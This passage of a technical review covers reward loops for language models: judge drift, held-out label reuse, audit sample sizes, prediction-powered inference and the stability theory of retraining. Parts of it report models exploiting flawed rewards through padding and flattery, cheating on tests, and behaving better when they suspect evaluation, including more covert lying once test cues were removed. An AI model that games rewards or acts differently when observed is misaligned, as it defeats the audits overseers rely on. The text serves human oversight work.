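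The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model that other researchers trained on the full WebInstruct collection.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
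| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero and slightly outscored General-Reasoner while using a twentieth as much human data. The smaller model closed less than half the gap.

R-Few's questions also drifted less than R-Zero's. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It then recovered, but mainly because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. In R-Few, which had human examples in the prompt, both variety and length stayed steady.

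It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the human data, because R-Few also adds the difficulty filter and a warm-up stage that teaches the challenger the required format. With the full system, the larger model scored 71.0 in mathematics and 38.9 in general reasoning. When Yu and colleagues removed one part at a time, the scores fell to 68.0 and 37.4 without training the challenger, 69.1 and 37.9 without the warm-up, and 69.1 and 38.1 without the filter.

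All of these still score above R-Zero, which averages 67.6 and 36.3 on the same tests. None of these parts alone accounts for the whole gain, so the human data probably helped. But Yu and colleagues didn't test the system with only the human data removed, which would have measured the data's contribution directly.

They did find that the choice of human data matters. When they drew examples from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. They see this as a way for developers to steer the loop. The result also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the reference data determine the end state.

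### Testing the judge on labels it never trains on

Held-out data can reveal when progress inside a loop is illusory. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a loop that temporarily improved a model's scores on the kind of programming problem it trained on, but the gains didn't carry over to HumanEval, a separate test. Small tests can also be misleading. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a difference of two to four points comes from three to seven of them.

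*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) best demonstrates how a fixed set of human labels can test a language model used as a judge. Companies often use such a judge to score their product's answers. If the scores change, either the product or the judge may have changed, since the judge's provider can update it without notice. Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ratings, the judge must have changed.

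The monitoring works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. Each rescored answer raises or lowers the winnings, and an alarm sounds when they pass a threshold. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 10%, however often anyone looks. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs on assistant answers where nothing had changed.

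Li tested the method by switching the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 human-rated answers, and one rescored for every five product answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 rated answers, and one rescored for every 20 product answers, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each type of answer. A fixed set can therefore detect a subtle change in a judge, but only if it is large enough and developers rescore answers from it often.

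In an adaptive reward loop, developers change the judge on purpose, so they would look for a growing gap between it and the human labels. Li's monitor tracks the average gap, which might not move if a judge began to overrate padded answers and underrate concise ones by the same amount. Developers would need to track the two kinds of answer separately to catch this. Li also notes that the labels have to remain a valid standard, so people need to refresh the set if their own standards change.

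### How reuse wears out a held-out set

Testing a judge doesn't change the labels, but acting on the result can make the next test misleading. Suppose 100 judges that all guess at random are tested on the same 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Each judge's score typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 points. The best of the 100 will score about 54% and look better than chance, but it would score about 50% on new labels.

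Results can mislead more when developers build on them. Suppose they reverse the verdicts of every judge that scored below 50%, then let all 100 judges vote. The vote will agree with about 60% of the held-out labels but be worthless on new ones. The 100 scores contain enough information about the held-out labels to fit the vote to them, even though no judge had access to the labels.

Developers of a reward loop risk overfitting to a set of human labels when they reuse it to choose between reward models, adjust the KL coefficient or decide when to stop. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists tuning settings and checking when to stop among the common ways to overfit a held-out set.

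Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developers and the held-out data. Developers might ask how often a new judge agrees with people. The program calculates the answer on both the training and held-out labels. If the two figures are close, it reports only the training figure, so the developers learn almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It also adds noise to the threshold. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

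The noise limits how much any answer can depend on a single label. Dwork and colleagues prove that this keeps the answers accurate even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the label set, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting.

This protection requires either a lot of noise or many labels. With 2,000 labels and a tolerance of five points, the simpler of the two bounds requires noise that averages two points if the budget allows one noisy answer, and ten points if it allows five. Noise that large would hide most differences between judges. The full theorem also requires the noise to be small compared with the tolerance, which takes far more labels, about 11 million for 100 questions, 95% confidence and a budget of two. If developers fixed all 100 questions in advance, about 1,700 labels would be enough.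 The theorem's constants are conservative, so Thresholdout may work with far fewer labels in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

A second method from the same paper, SparseValidate, suits a reward loop better. Developers learn only whether each judge passed or failed, and testing stops after a set number of failures. If 20 judges are tested in turn on 2,000 labels, with two failures allowed, the first 19 results can form only 191 different sequences, so at most 191 different judges could reach the 20th test. For a judge chosen in advance, the chance that its score is off by five points or more is below 0.01%. Multiplying by 191 puts the chance for the 20th judge below 2%. After the second failure, the developers need new labels, such as a fresh audit sample.

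### Kinds of answer that the set lacks

Even a fixed set that nobody has overused can test a judge only on the answers in that set. For example, a reward model might agree with people on 75% of comparisons between answers of up to 200 words, but on only 40% of comparisons between padded answers of 800 words. If the fixed set contains only short answers, measured agreement will be 75% in every round. Once nine tenths of the policy's answers are padded, the reward model's actual agreement with people is 43.5%.

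*PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and points out that it can happen even when the judge hasn't changed. Meta's September reward model is a likely example, since it agreed with annotators far less often on October's comparisons. A test set frozen in September wouldn't have shown the drop.

Giving more weight to rare cases helps only if the set contains enough of them. With ten padded comparisons among 1,000, the estimate for padded answers could easily be wrong by 16 points, and with none, weighting can't help. Li's monitor has the same limit because its answers stay fixed when the product changes. This makes it possible to attribute changes in the monitor's results to the judge with confidence, but the monitor can't measure how the judge handles the product's new answers.

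Even if developers mix the fixed set into training, the reward model still has to extrapolate to new kinds of answers. People have to label some of the policy's current outputs to cover those answers, and adding these labels means the set is no longer fixed. Developers can keep the original items as a separate group so they can still compare scores across rounds.

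## The case for human audits at set intervals

People have to label some of the policy's current answers to find new kinds of fault, but they may not have to do it in every round. Supporters of audits would use an automatic reward to score every answer and have people check a sample of the scores at set intervals.

If people label 1,000 answers per audit, auditing every tenth round of a 100-round run takes 10,000 labels, while auditing every round takes 100,000. Audits also work at any scale, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many answers people label and hardly at all on how many the policy wrote. With 1,000 labels, developers can measure a judge's error rate on ten million answers about as precisely as on 100,000. To run an audit, they don't need a theory of how the loop behaves or a guess about what the policy has learned to exploit.

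### One audit, step by step

Suppose a judge marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. To audit it, developers draw a random sample of the current policy's answers. They leave out answers from earlier rounds, which would make a recent fault harder to detect. They also fix the sample before anyone looks at the scores, so that nobody can drop awkward cases.

People then label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, because the verdicts could sway them and make the judge look more accurate than it is. Labels from another model are a poor substitute for human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* acknowledges this weakness in its own tests. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly with a model.

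Next, the developers compare the two sets of verdicts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 120 that people reject and rejects 30 that people accept. Agreement is then 85%, and the judge's acceptance rate is 9 percentage points higher than people's. The developers need both figures because opposite errors cancel in the acceptance rate.

The developers compare the results with thresholds they chose in advance. If the judge passes, the loop continues until the next audit. If it fails, the developers can relabel the kinds of answer it gets wrong, retrain the reward and the policy, or roll both back to an earlier version.

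### How many answers people have to read

If a fault occurs in a share f of answers, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a fault occurs in 0.1% of answers, 2,995 labels give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A sample of 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time. A fault ten times rarer takes about 30,000 labels to find with the same probability, but would still affect about 1,000 of every ten million answers. These figures assume that labellers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice only half the cases, they need to read about 6,000 answers for the same chance of catching a 0.1% fault.

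Common errors are much easier to measure. If the judge agrees with people on a share p of n random answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 1,000 labels, the margin of error is 2.2 points at 85% agreement and 2.7 points at 75%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. If the threshold is 83% and the audit finds 85% agreement, the true figure could still be 82.8%. Developers who want good evidence that the judge is above the threshold would then have to label more answers or treat the result as a failure.

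Comparing two audits is less precise, because both contain sampling error. If agreement really falls from 75% to 70%, two audits of 1,000 labels each will show a statistically significant drop only about 70% of the time. Larger drops take far fewer labels to detect, and 200 would have been enough to show that the accuracy of Meta's September reward model had fallen 15 points within a month.

### Choosing which answers to read

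Labelling a random sample wastes most of the labels when faults are rare. Overoptimisation moves the policy towards answers that the reward overrates, so it is sensible to check high-scoring answers. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.1% of all answers, but 90% of the faulty answers are among the top-scoring 5%. The fault then affects 1.8% of those top answers, and labelling 165 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

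A sample chosen this way makes the fault look more common than it is. If people label 500 top answers and 500 others, they can expect to find about nine faults, or 0.9% of the sample. To correct this, developers weight each label by its group's share of all answers divided by its share of the sample. Top answers get a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the others get 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Nine faults among the top answers then give an estimate of 0.09%. Occasionally an audit will also find a fault among the other answers, which counts for 19 times as much. Over many audits, these faults add an average of 0.01%, which brings the average estimate to the true rate of 0.1%.

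The correction works only if every answer has some chance of selection. If people read only the top 5%, they can't learn about the rest by weighting the answers they read.

The best sample for finding a fault also differs from the best sample for measuring it. Neyman allocation, a standard rule for measurement, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. In the example, it would assign about 40% of the labels to the top answers, while someone who only wanted to catch one case would assign them all there.

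Developers can also use a second model to predict which labels will be most informative, an approach called active testing. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces it to 2021 work by Kossen and colleagues, who also reweighted the labels to correct for the biased sample. *Scaling up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reports much more accurate results than random labelling. The second model could be smaller than the one under test, and it didn't need updating as labels came in. In an adaptive loop, though, the second model's predictions might go out of date between audits. Reweighting would still keep the estimate unbiased, but the estimate could become very noisy.

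An automatic monitor can also search for suspicious answers, if someone checks what it misses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor to count attempts by models to cheat on its tests. To estimate how many attempts the monitor missed, AISI ran it on cheating attempts that people had already identified, and it treated the resulting counts as lower bounds. Attempts that people have already found may be easier to spot than the rest, so this check could still overstate how much a monitor catches. Including some randomly chosen answers in every audit guards against this.

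### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

A judge can reduce the number of human labels an audit needs, even if the judge is biased. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge scores a large number of answers and people label a small random sample. The sample reveals the judge's average error, and developers subtract it:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample.

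In the earlier example, people accepted 70% of 1,000 answers and the judge accepted 79%. If the judge accepts 80% of another 100,000 answers, subtracting the 9-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 71%. Its margin of error is 2.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the human labels alone.

The remaining error comes almost entirely from the 1,000 human labels, so having the judge score a million more answers would barely help. If the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to people's, the correction can add noise. PPI++, a refined version, therefore takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human one. The best weight for the corrected estimate here is about 0.7, which gives 70.7% with a margin of 2.2 points. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 1,640 human labels.

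### A limit on what the judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how far such corrections can go. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

however many answers it scores. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the policy gives acceptable answers. In that case 1,000 human labels are worth at most 2,000, so an audit can save no more than half the labelling.

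For example, suppose 90% of a good policy's answers are acceptable and the judge is wrong on 10% of all answers. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are bad answers. Even if it rejects every bad answer and its only mistakes are rejecting good ones, half its rejections are wrong. In that case, ρ² is 0.44, and the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by 1.8.

The proof requires yes-or-no scores, answers drawn uniformly at random and an unbiased estimate. It treats the judge as a black box and doesn't model which prompts the judge is more likely to get wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from two to four, so it can exceed two on tasks where checking is much easier than answering.

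In experiments with models from 2024, the possible gain usually stayed well below two on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, but sometimes came close to two on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

A high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge will help. Suppose people accept 90% of answers and a judge rejects 10% at random. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time and matches their overall acceptance rate, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are bad.

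A judge that is worse than the policy can also give better models lower scores. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions and a group of models that correctly answer every question the judge gets right. These models differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, so a model that answers more of those correctly disagrees with the judge more often and receives a lower score. A loop that used this judge as its reward would penalize the policy for improving.

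Later work has mostly tried to use labels more efficiently within the limit or to change the conditions behind it. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) divides a budget between cheap automatic ratings and expensive human ones, and finds the biggest savings where some examples are much harder than others. Dorner and colleagues tried dividing questions into groups, but for leading models the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next. The extended method no longer assumes a fixed sampling plan, an assumption that an audit would break by following up on suspicious results.

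Another approach corrects for the judge's known error rates. In the running example, the judge accepts about 96% of the answers that people accept and 40% of those they reject. If it accepts 80% of a large set, the estimated true acceptance rate is (80 − 40)/(96 − 40), or about 71%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of correction with prediction-powered inference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers. In an adaptive loop, though, error rates measured at the last audit may no longer hold, because the policy may have learned to write bad answers that the judge accepts.

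For preference comparisons, an AI judge can save very few human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 as a judge on about 55,000 human comparisons between chatbots and found that it agreed with people 68% of the time. If each side wins half the comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.13. At that level, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth about 1,150 human labels alone. The paper's remedy is to train a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and use only those verdicts. For now, developers should probably budget for audits on the assumption that the judge will save less than half the labels.

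### From finding a fault to fixing it

An audit that finds a gap doesn't change the policy unless the developers use the result in training. They have to find out which answers the judge overrates and lower those scores relative to the others. If the judge overrates answers by nine points on average, subtracting nine points from every score won't change how the policy trains, because only differences between scores affect it.

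The audit may find too few examples of a fault to correct the reward model. If the fault appears in 0.1% of answers, 3,000 labels will typically include three cases, and three corrections among 30,000 comparisons would hardly affect the model. Developers would need to search the logs for similar answers and have people compare them with answers that lack the fault. Those labels then become training data, so the next audit needs a fresh sample.

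Even after the reward is corrected, the policy may keep its old exploits, as Wolf and colleagues saw, or find new ones, as Baldo and colleagues reported. This is a reason to audit again soon after a repair instead of waiting for the next scheduled audit.

Rolling back to an earlier version removes any exploits the policy has learned since. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for its Claude Mythos Preview model after researchers found unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, a Romanian article based on Axios reporting. A later internal review found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including opportunities to cheat and badly configured tasks. If the developers had restarted from the earlier version without fixing such environments, the model could have learned the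 same behaviour again.

Regular audits make rollback more practical if developers save the policy and the reward model after each passed audit. If a later audit fails, developers lose at most one interval of training, plus any training that happened while people were labelling.

### Whether the model behaves the same when examined

All these calculations assume that the policy behaves the same way in the audit as it does elsewhere. Suppose it shows a fault in 1% of ordinary answers, but in only 0.1% of answers to prompts that look like a test. Collecting more labels in the audit would then make the estimate of the 0.1% rate more precise without revealing the 1% rate.

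Recent models often suspect they are being tested. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than earlier models did, and said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

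A model may consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. If it suspected a test even in ordinary use, it might behave the same in tests and in ordinary use. The 96% figure alone doesn't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell the two apart.

Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

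An earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the direction of the effect by editing models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that removing references to a test increased covert actions such as lying or breaking rules, and adding such references reduced them. An audit built from obvious test scenarios could therefore underestimate how often a model misbehaves.

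Sampling from ordinary logs avoids much of this problem. If developers choose which answers to audit after the policy has written them, there is no separate test for the policy to recognise. People can also audit verdicts a judge has already given, which helps if the judge might be more careful when there are signs of a check. But answers logged during training show only how the policy behaves when a reward always follows. To learn how it behaves with users, developers also have to audit answers from real use. A large difference in fault rates on similar prompts between tests, training and real use would be a sign that the model treats them differently.

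## Whether a stable end point is also a good one

When an adaptive loop stops changing, its developers have no further reason to retrain. Researchers disagree about how much this stability should reassure developers. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, retraining leads to a single stable model close to the best one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available.

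The dispute matters for reward loops because an anchor can make a loop converge without bringing it near what people want. For instance, Fu and colleagues' proof that a self-rewarding loop converges doesn't require the answer the loop favours to be correct.

### The conditions for convergence

The 2020 theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it rises at least as steeply as a parabola of curvature c on either side of its minimum. The loss must also be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most b when a data point moves by one unit. Finally, changing the model by one unit must move the data by at most ε on average.

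Suppose two models differ by one unit. The data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most ε × b. Given the curvature, this moves the best-fitting model by at most

q = ε × b / c.

If q is below 1, each round shrinks the distance between any two models to at most q times what it was. The loop then has exactly one stable point and converges to it from any starting model. After k rounds, the model's distance from that point is at most q^k times the original distance.

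In the earlier coin example, q is 0.2, so each retraining cuts the forecast's distance from the stable point to a fifth.

A second theorem limits the distance between any stable point and any performative optimum to 2mε/c, where m is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. For the coin, the limit is 20 percentage points and the actual distance is about 8.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why strong convexity is needed. Suppose the loss is linear in the model θ, given by y × θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the data point y is 0.01 times the current model. If the current model is positive, so is y, and the retrained model is −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even though the model barely affects the data. Training a policy without a KL penalty has the same weakness, because average reward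 is linear in the policy's probabilities.

### How a loop can settle on the worst model

The example from Miller and colleagues can satisfy all three conditions. In one version, the model is a single number θ, the data point is z = 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For fixed data, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round multiplies θ by 0.8. If θ starts at 10, it moves to 8, then 6.4, and approaches 0, the only stable point.

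But the data move with the model. Substituting 0.8θ for z gives a loss in use of −0.3θ², which is −30 at the start, −19.2 after one round and 0, its maximum, at the stable point. Each round lowers the loss on the latest data but raises the loss in use. If models range from −10 to 10, the limit on distance is 16, which rules out no model because none is more than 10 from the stable point.

Developers couldn't detect the problem using only data from the stable point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that developers can check stability by refitting the model to current data, but checking optimality requires data that other models would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes work that uses stability as a proxy for optimality, partly because stability is easier to certify.

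In a reward loop, even the optimal policy may be the wrong target. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower a model's loss once it is deployed. Learning fits the current data better, while steering changes the data so that it is easier to predict. A policy could likewise raise its score by writing better answers or by making the next judge more lenient. If the labels are unreliable, the policy with the highest score after retraining could be further from human intent than the stable policy.

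### Convergence through regularisation

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and the consequences of actions. Its smallest example has one situation and two actions. If the agent chooses the first action a fraction θ of the time, that action can pay 0.5 − 0.2θ and the second 0.5 + 0.2θ. Always choosing the second is stable and earns 0.5 per step. Choosing the first a quarter of the time earns 0.525 per step on average, because it makes the second action pay more.

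To make repeated retraining converge, they charge the agent for concentrating on a few situations and actions. The charge is λ/2 times the sum of the squares of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The loop converges to a stable policy if

λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

Here S is the number of situations, ε_r measures how strongly the policy affects the rewards, and ε_p measures how strongly it affects the consequences of actions. The discount γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.

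With ten situations, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, the theorem requires λ to exceed about 76,000. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the agent would almost ignore the reward and spread its choices as evenly as possible. A typical loop may not need such a large λ. In grid-world simulations, the loop converged once λ was large enough, and converged faster as λ increased. With λ at 1, it failed to converge when the other agents responded very sharply to the policy.

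Mandal and colleagues prove that as the policy's influence on its environment shrinks to zero, so does the reward lost relative to the performative optimum. When that influence is strong, their result allows a large loss. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a different regulariser, an entropy bonus, to seek the optimum directly, but it also assumes that the environment responds smoothly.

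### When a KL penalty leaves one end point

The condition for convergence is much simpler for a model that gives one answer per prompt. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how far the best policy moves when the reward changes. Without regularisation, the best policy can change abruptly. For example, if two answers tie for the highest reward, adding 0.001 to the reward for one makes the best policy choose it every time.

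An entropy bonus, which pays the policy for spreading its probabilities, prevents such jumps. Xu's proof also works for a KL penalty with a fixed reference, because the reference affects the old and new policies in the same way. If no answer's reward moves by more than δ, the best policy moves by at most

δ / (2β)

in total variation, which is the share of probability that shifts from some answers to others. Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy splits evenly between two answers. If one reward rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the limit is 10 percentage points. The policy actually moves 9.9 points, to 59.9%. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a similar limit, also with a factor of one half, for the exponential reweighting behind this calculation, and shows that the factor can't be lowered.

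When the judge responds to the policy, its sensitivity is a number L such that two policies a distance d apart, in total variation, lead to scores that differ by at most L × d. In the next round, the two policies are then at most L × d/(2β) apart. If L is below 2β, this distance shrinks every round, so the loop has a single fixed point and converges to it from any starting policy. The argument requires a fixed reference, a policy that reaches its optimum in each round, and a judge that depends only on the latest policy.

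A loop above the threshold can have several end points. Suppose the reference splits evenly between two answers, and the retrained judge gives each answer a score of L times the amount by which its share of the policy's outputs exceeds one half. With β = 0.5, the threshold for L is 1. At L = 0.8, the policy returns to an even split from any starting point. At L = 1.5, a policy that starts out slightly favouring either answer ends up giving that answer 93% of the time.

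The condition can require a severe penalty. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and a complete change of policy could flip a score from one extreme to the other, L is at least 2 and β has to exceed 1. No answer could then become more than about seven times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001, which would meet the condition only if L were below 0.0002.

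A loop with only one fixed point can still settle on a bad policy. Suppose a judge scores padded answers one point above concise ones, whatever the policy does. Its sensitivity is zero, so the condition holds for any β. But the policy ends up writing more padded answers than the reference does, wherever it starts.

### One loop with each anchor in turn

A loop with one number makes the anchors easier to compare. Let x measure the padding in the policy's answers, and suppose people want x = 0. Each round trains the policy to a new value of

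1 + 0.8x.

The 1 is the judge's constant bias toward padding. The 0.8 is feedback, since each unit of padding in the current answers adds 0.8 to the next value. Starting from 0, the policy moves to 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, and settles at 5, where 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.

Suppose that people supply 10% of the labels and always ask for zero padding. The next value is 0.9 × (1 + 0.8x), and the loop settles at 0.9/0.28, or 3.21. If people supply half the labels, it settles at 0.83. The human labels can be new or fixed, as long as their share stays constant and they apply to the current answers. If a fixed set's share falls towards zero as the judge adds labels, the loop drifts back towards 5.

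A penalty of weight 0.5 on squared distance from a reference at 0 changes the next value to (1 + 0.8x)/1.5. The loop then settles at 1.43, the same value as when people supply a third of the labels. But the reference at 0 already has the amount of padding people want. With a reference at 2, the loop settles at 2.86.

If the reference follows the latest policy, the next value is (1 + 0.8x + 0.5x)/1.5 and the end point is 5 again. The penalty only slows the approach, so the gap shrinks by 13% per round instead of 20%.

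Audits that reset x to 0 every five rounds produce a cycle in which padding climbs to 3.36 and then drops back. The loop never converges, but its average over the five rounds is 2.31, which is closer to what people want than the 3.21 with 10% human labels. If each audit removes only half the padding, the peak rises to 4.02. Correcting the judge has a more lasting effect. If an audit leads developers to halve the judge's constant bias toward padding, the end point falls to 2.5 without any further resets.

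The differences grow if the feedback is stronger. At 1.05, each unit of padding adds more than a unit to the next value.

| Anchor | Result with feedback of 0.8 | Result with feedback of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | grows without limit |
| 10% human labels | 3.21 | 16.4 |
| 50% human labels | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Penalty of 0.5, reference fixed at 0 | 1.43 | 2.22 |
| Penalty of 0.5, reference follows the policy | 5 | grows without limit |
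| Reset to 0 every five rounds | cycle peaking at 3.36 | cycle peaking at 5.53 |

With feedback of 1.05, any constant human share above 4.8% makes the loop converge. But at 5% it converges to 380, which a developer who checked only for convergence would count as a success.

The same rule can be applied to a second number, which measures flattery. If the human labels cover only padding, flattery still rises to 5 at the lower feedback level, even when people supply half the padding labels. A fixed reference policy without flattery holds it at 1.43, even though nobody was looking for it. Resetting the whole policy on a schedule also removes flattery. But if developers reset the policy only when an audit finds a fault, and the audit checks only for padding, flattery could keep growing.

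Convergence in this model depends on how much feedback remains after anchoring. Human labels and a fixed reference both reduce it, while scheduled resets prevent runaway growth without making the loop converge. Uniqueness follows automatically here because a straight-line rule can't have several separate fixed points. In more complicated loops, a KL penalty with L below 2β can ensure uniqueness, and so can the large share of reference data in the theorem by Wei and colleagues.

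Neither of those conditions involves what people want. A loop will end close to human intent only if its anchor pulls toward that intent strongly enough to counter the judge's errors. Accurate labels pull toward that intent for the faults they cover, but a reference policy does so only if it already behaves well.

### When the stable signal is what people want

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of equation. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives prominence to those with high predictions. Watch time then depends partly on the prediction and partly on the video's quality. Quality is a stable signal because the model doesn't affect it. If a and k are the strengths of quality and feedback, and w is a penalty on large predictions, retraining gives

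next prediction = (a × quality + k × current prediction) / (1 + w).

If k is positive and below 1 + w, the predictions converge to quality multiplied by a/(1 + w − k). The ranking of videos then follows quality, however small a is. When a is 0.1, k is 0.9 and there is no penalty, the error from the initial predictions shrinks by 10% per round, so 22 rounds remove 90% of it.

If the stable signal in a reward loop is good human judgment, a little of it could therefore outweigh a lot of feedback. But any signal the model doesn't influence is stable, whether or not it is good. In the padding loop, the stable signal is the judge's constant preference for padding, and feedback makes its effect five times as large. If labellers habitually preferred long answers, feedback would amplify that preference in the same way.

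Uneven feedback can also spoil the ranking. Suppose a concise answer has a stable signal of 1 and feedback of 0.5, while a padded answer has a stable signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.9. Their scores settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the padded answer ranks higher. A penalty with w = 1 changes the scores to 0.67 and 0.45 and restores the right order. The penalty improves the result here even though the loop would have converged without it.

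Hardt applies the idea to language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh real text and the latest model generates the rest, the error halves in about seven rounds. If developers also keep all the generated text from earlier rounds, the error eventually falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the loop has already run.

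The error disappears completely because the generated text only copies the current model. A judge with its own bias keeps adding error, which is why using 10% human labels still left the padding at 3.21. But the slow rate suggests that developers of reward loops should keep old human comparisons and be ready to discard the judge's old labels.

### Conditions that language models break

Strong convexity is the assumption that most clearly fails, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. The theorem from 2020 therefore doesn't apply. The KL argument avoids this problem by treating the policy as a list of probabilities, but real training adjusts weights and stops short of the exact optimum.

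The assumption that influence is limited and smooth is also doubtful. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on influence "patently false in practice", mainly because people often act on thresholds. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), they cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students' actual chances of graduating jump at a cutoff in their predicted chances. Reward loops can contain thresholds too. If a filter keeps only pairs above a certain score, a small change in the policy can replace much of the next round's data.

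A threshold can leave a loop with no stable model. For example, if the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 when it is higher, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1. A forecaster can solve this by choosing randomly between 0.5 and 0.501 with equal probability. The outcomes then split evenly, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on them.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result for training methods with no regret, meaning that the average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random mixture of the models from all rounds is then approximately stable, no matter how the data change in response to the models. Their later method needs far fewer deployments but requires a convex loss.

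These results weaken stability as evidence of quality. If a suitable mixture is stable however the data respond, even when the response leads away from what people want, stability can't show that the result is good.

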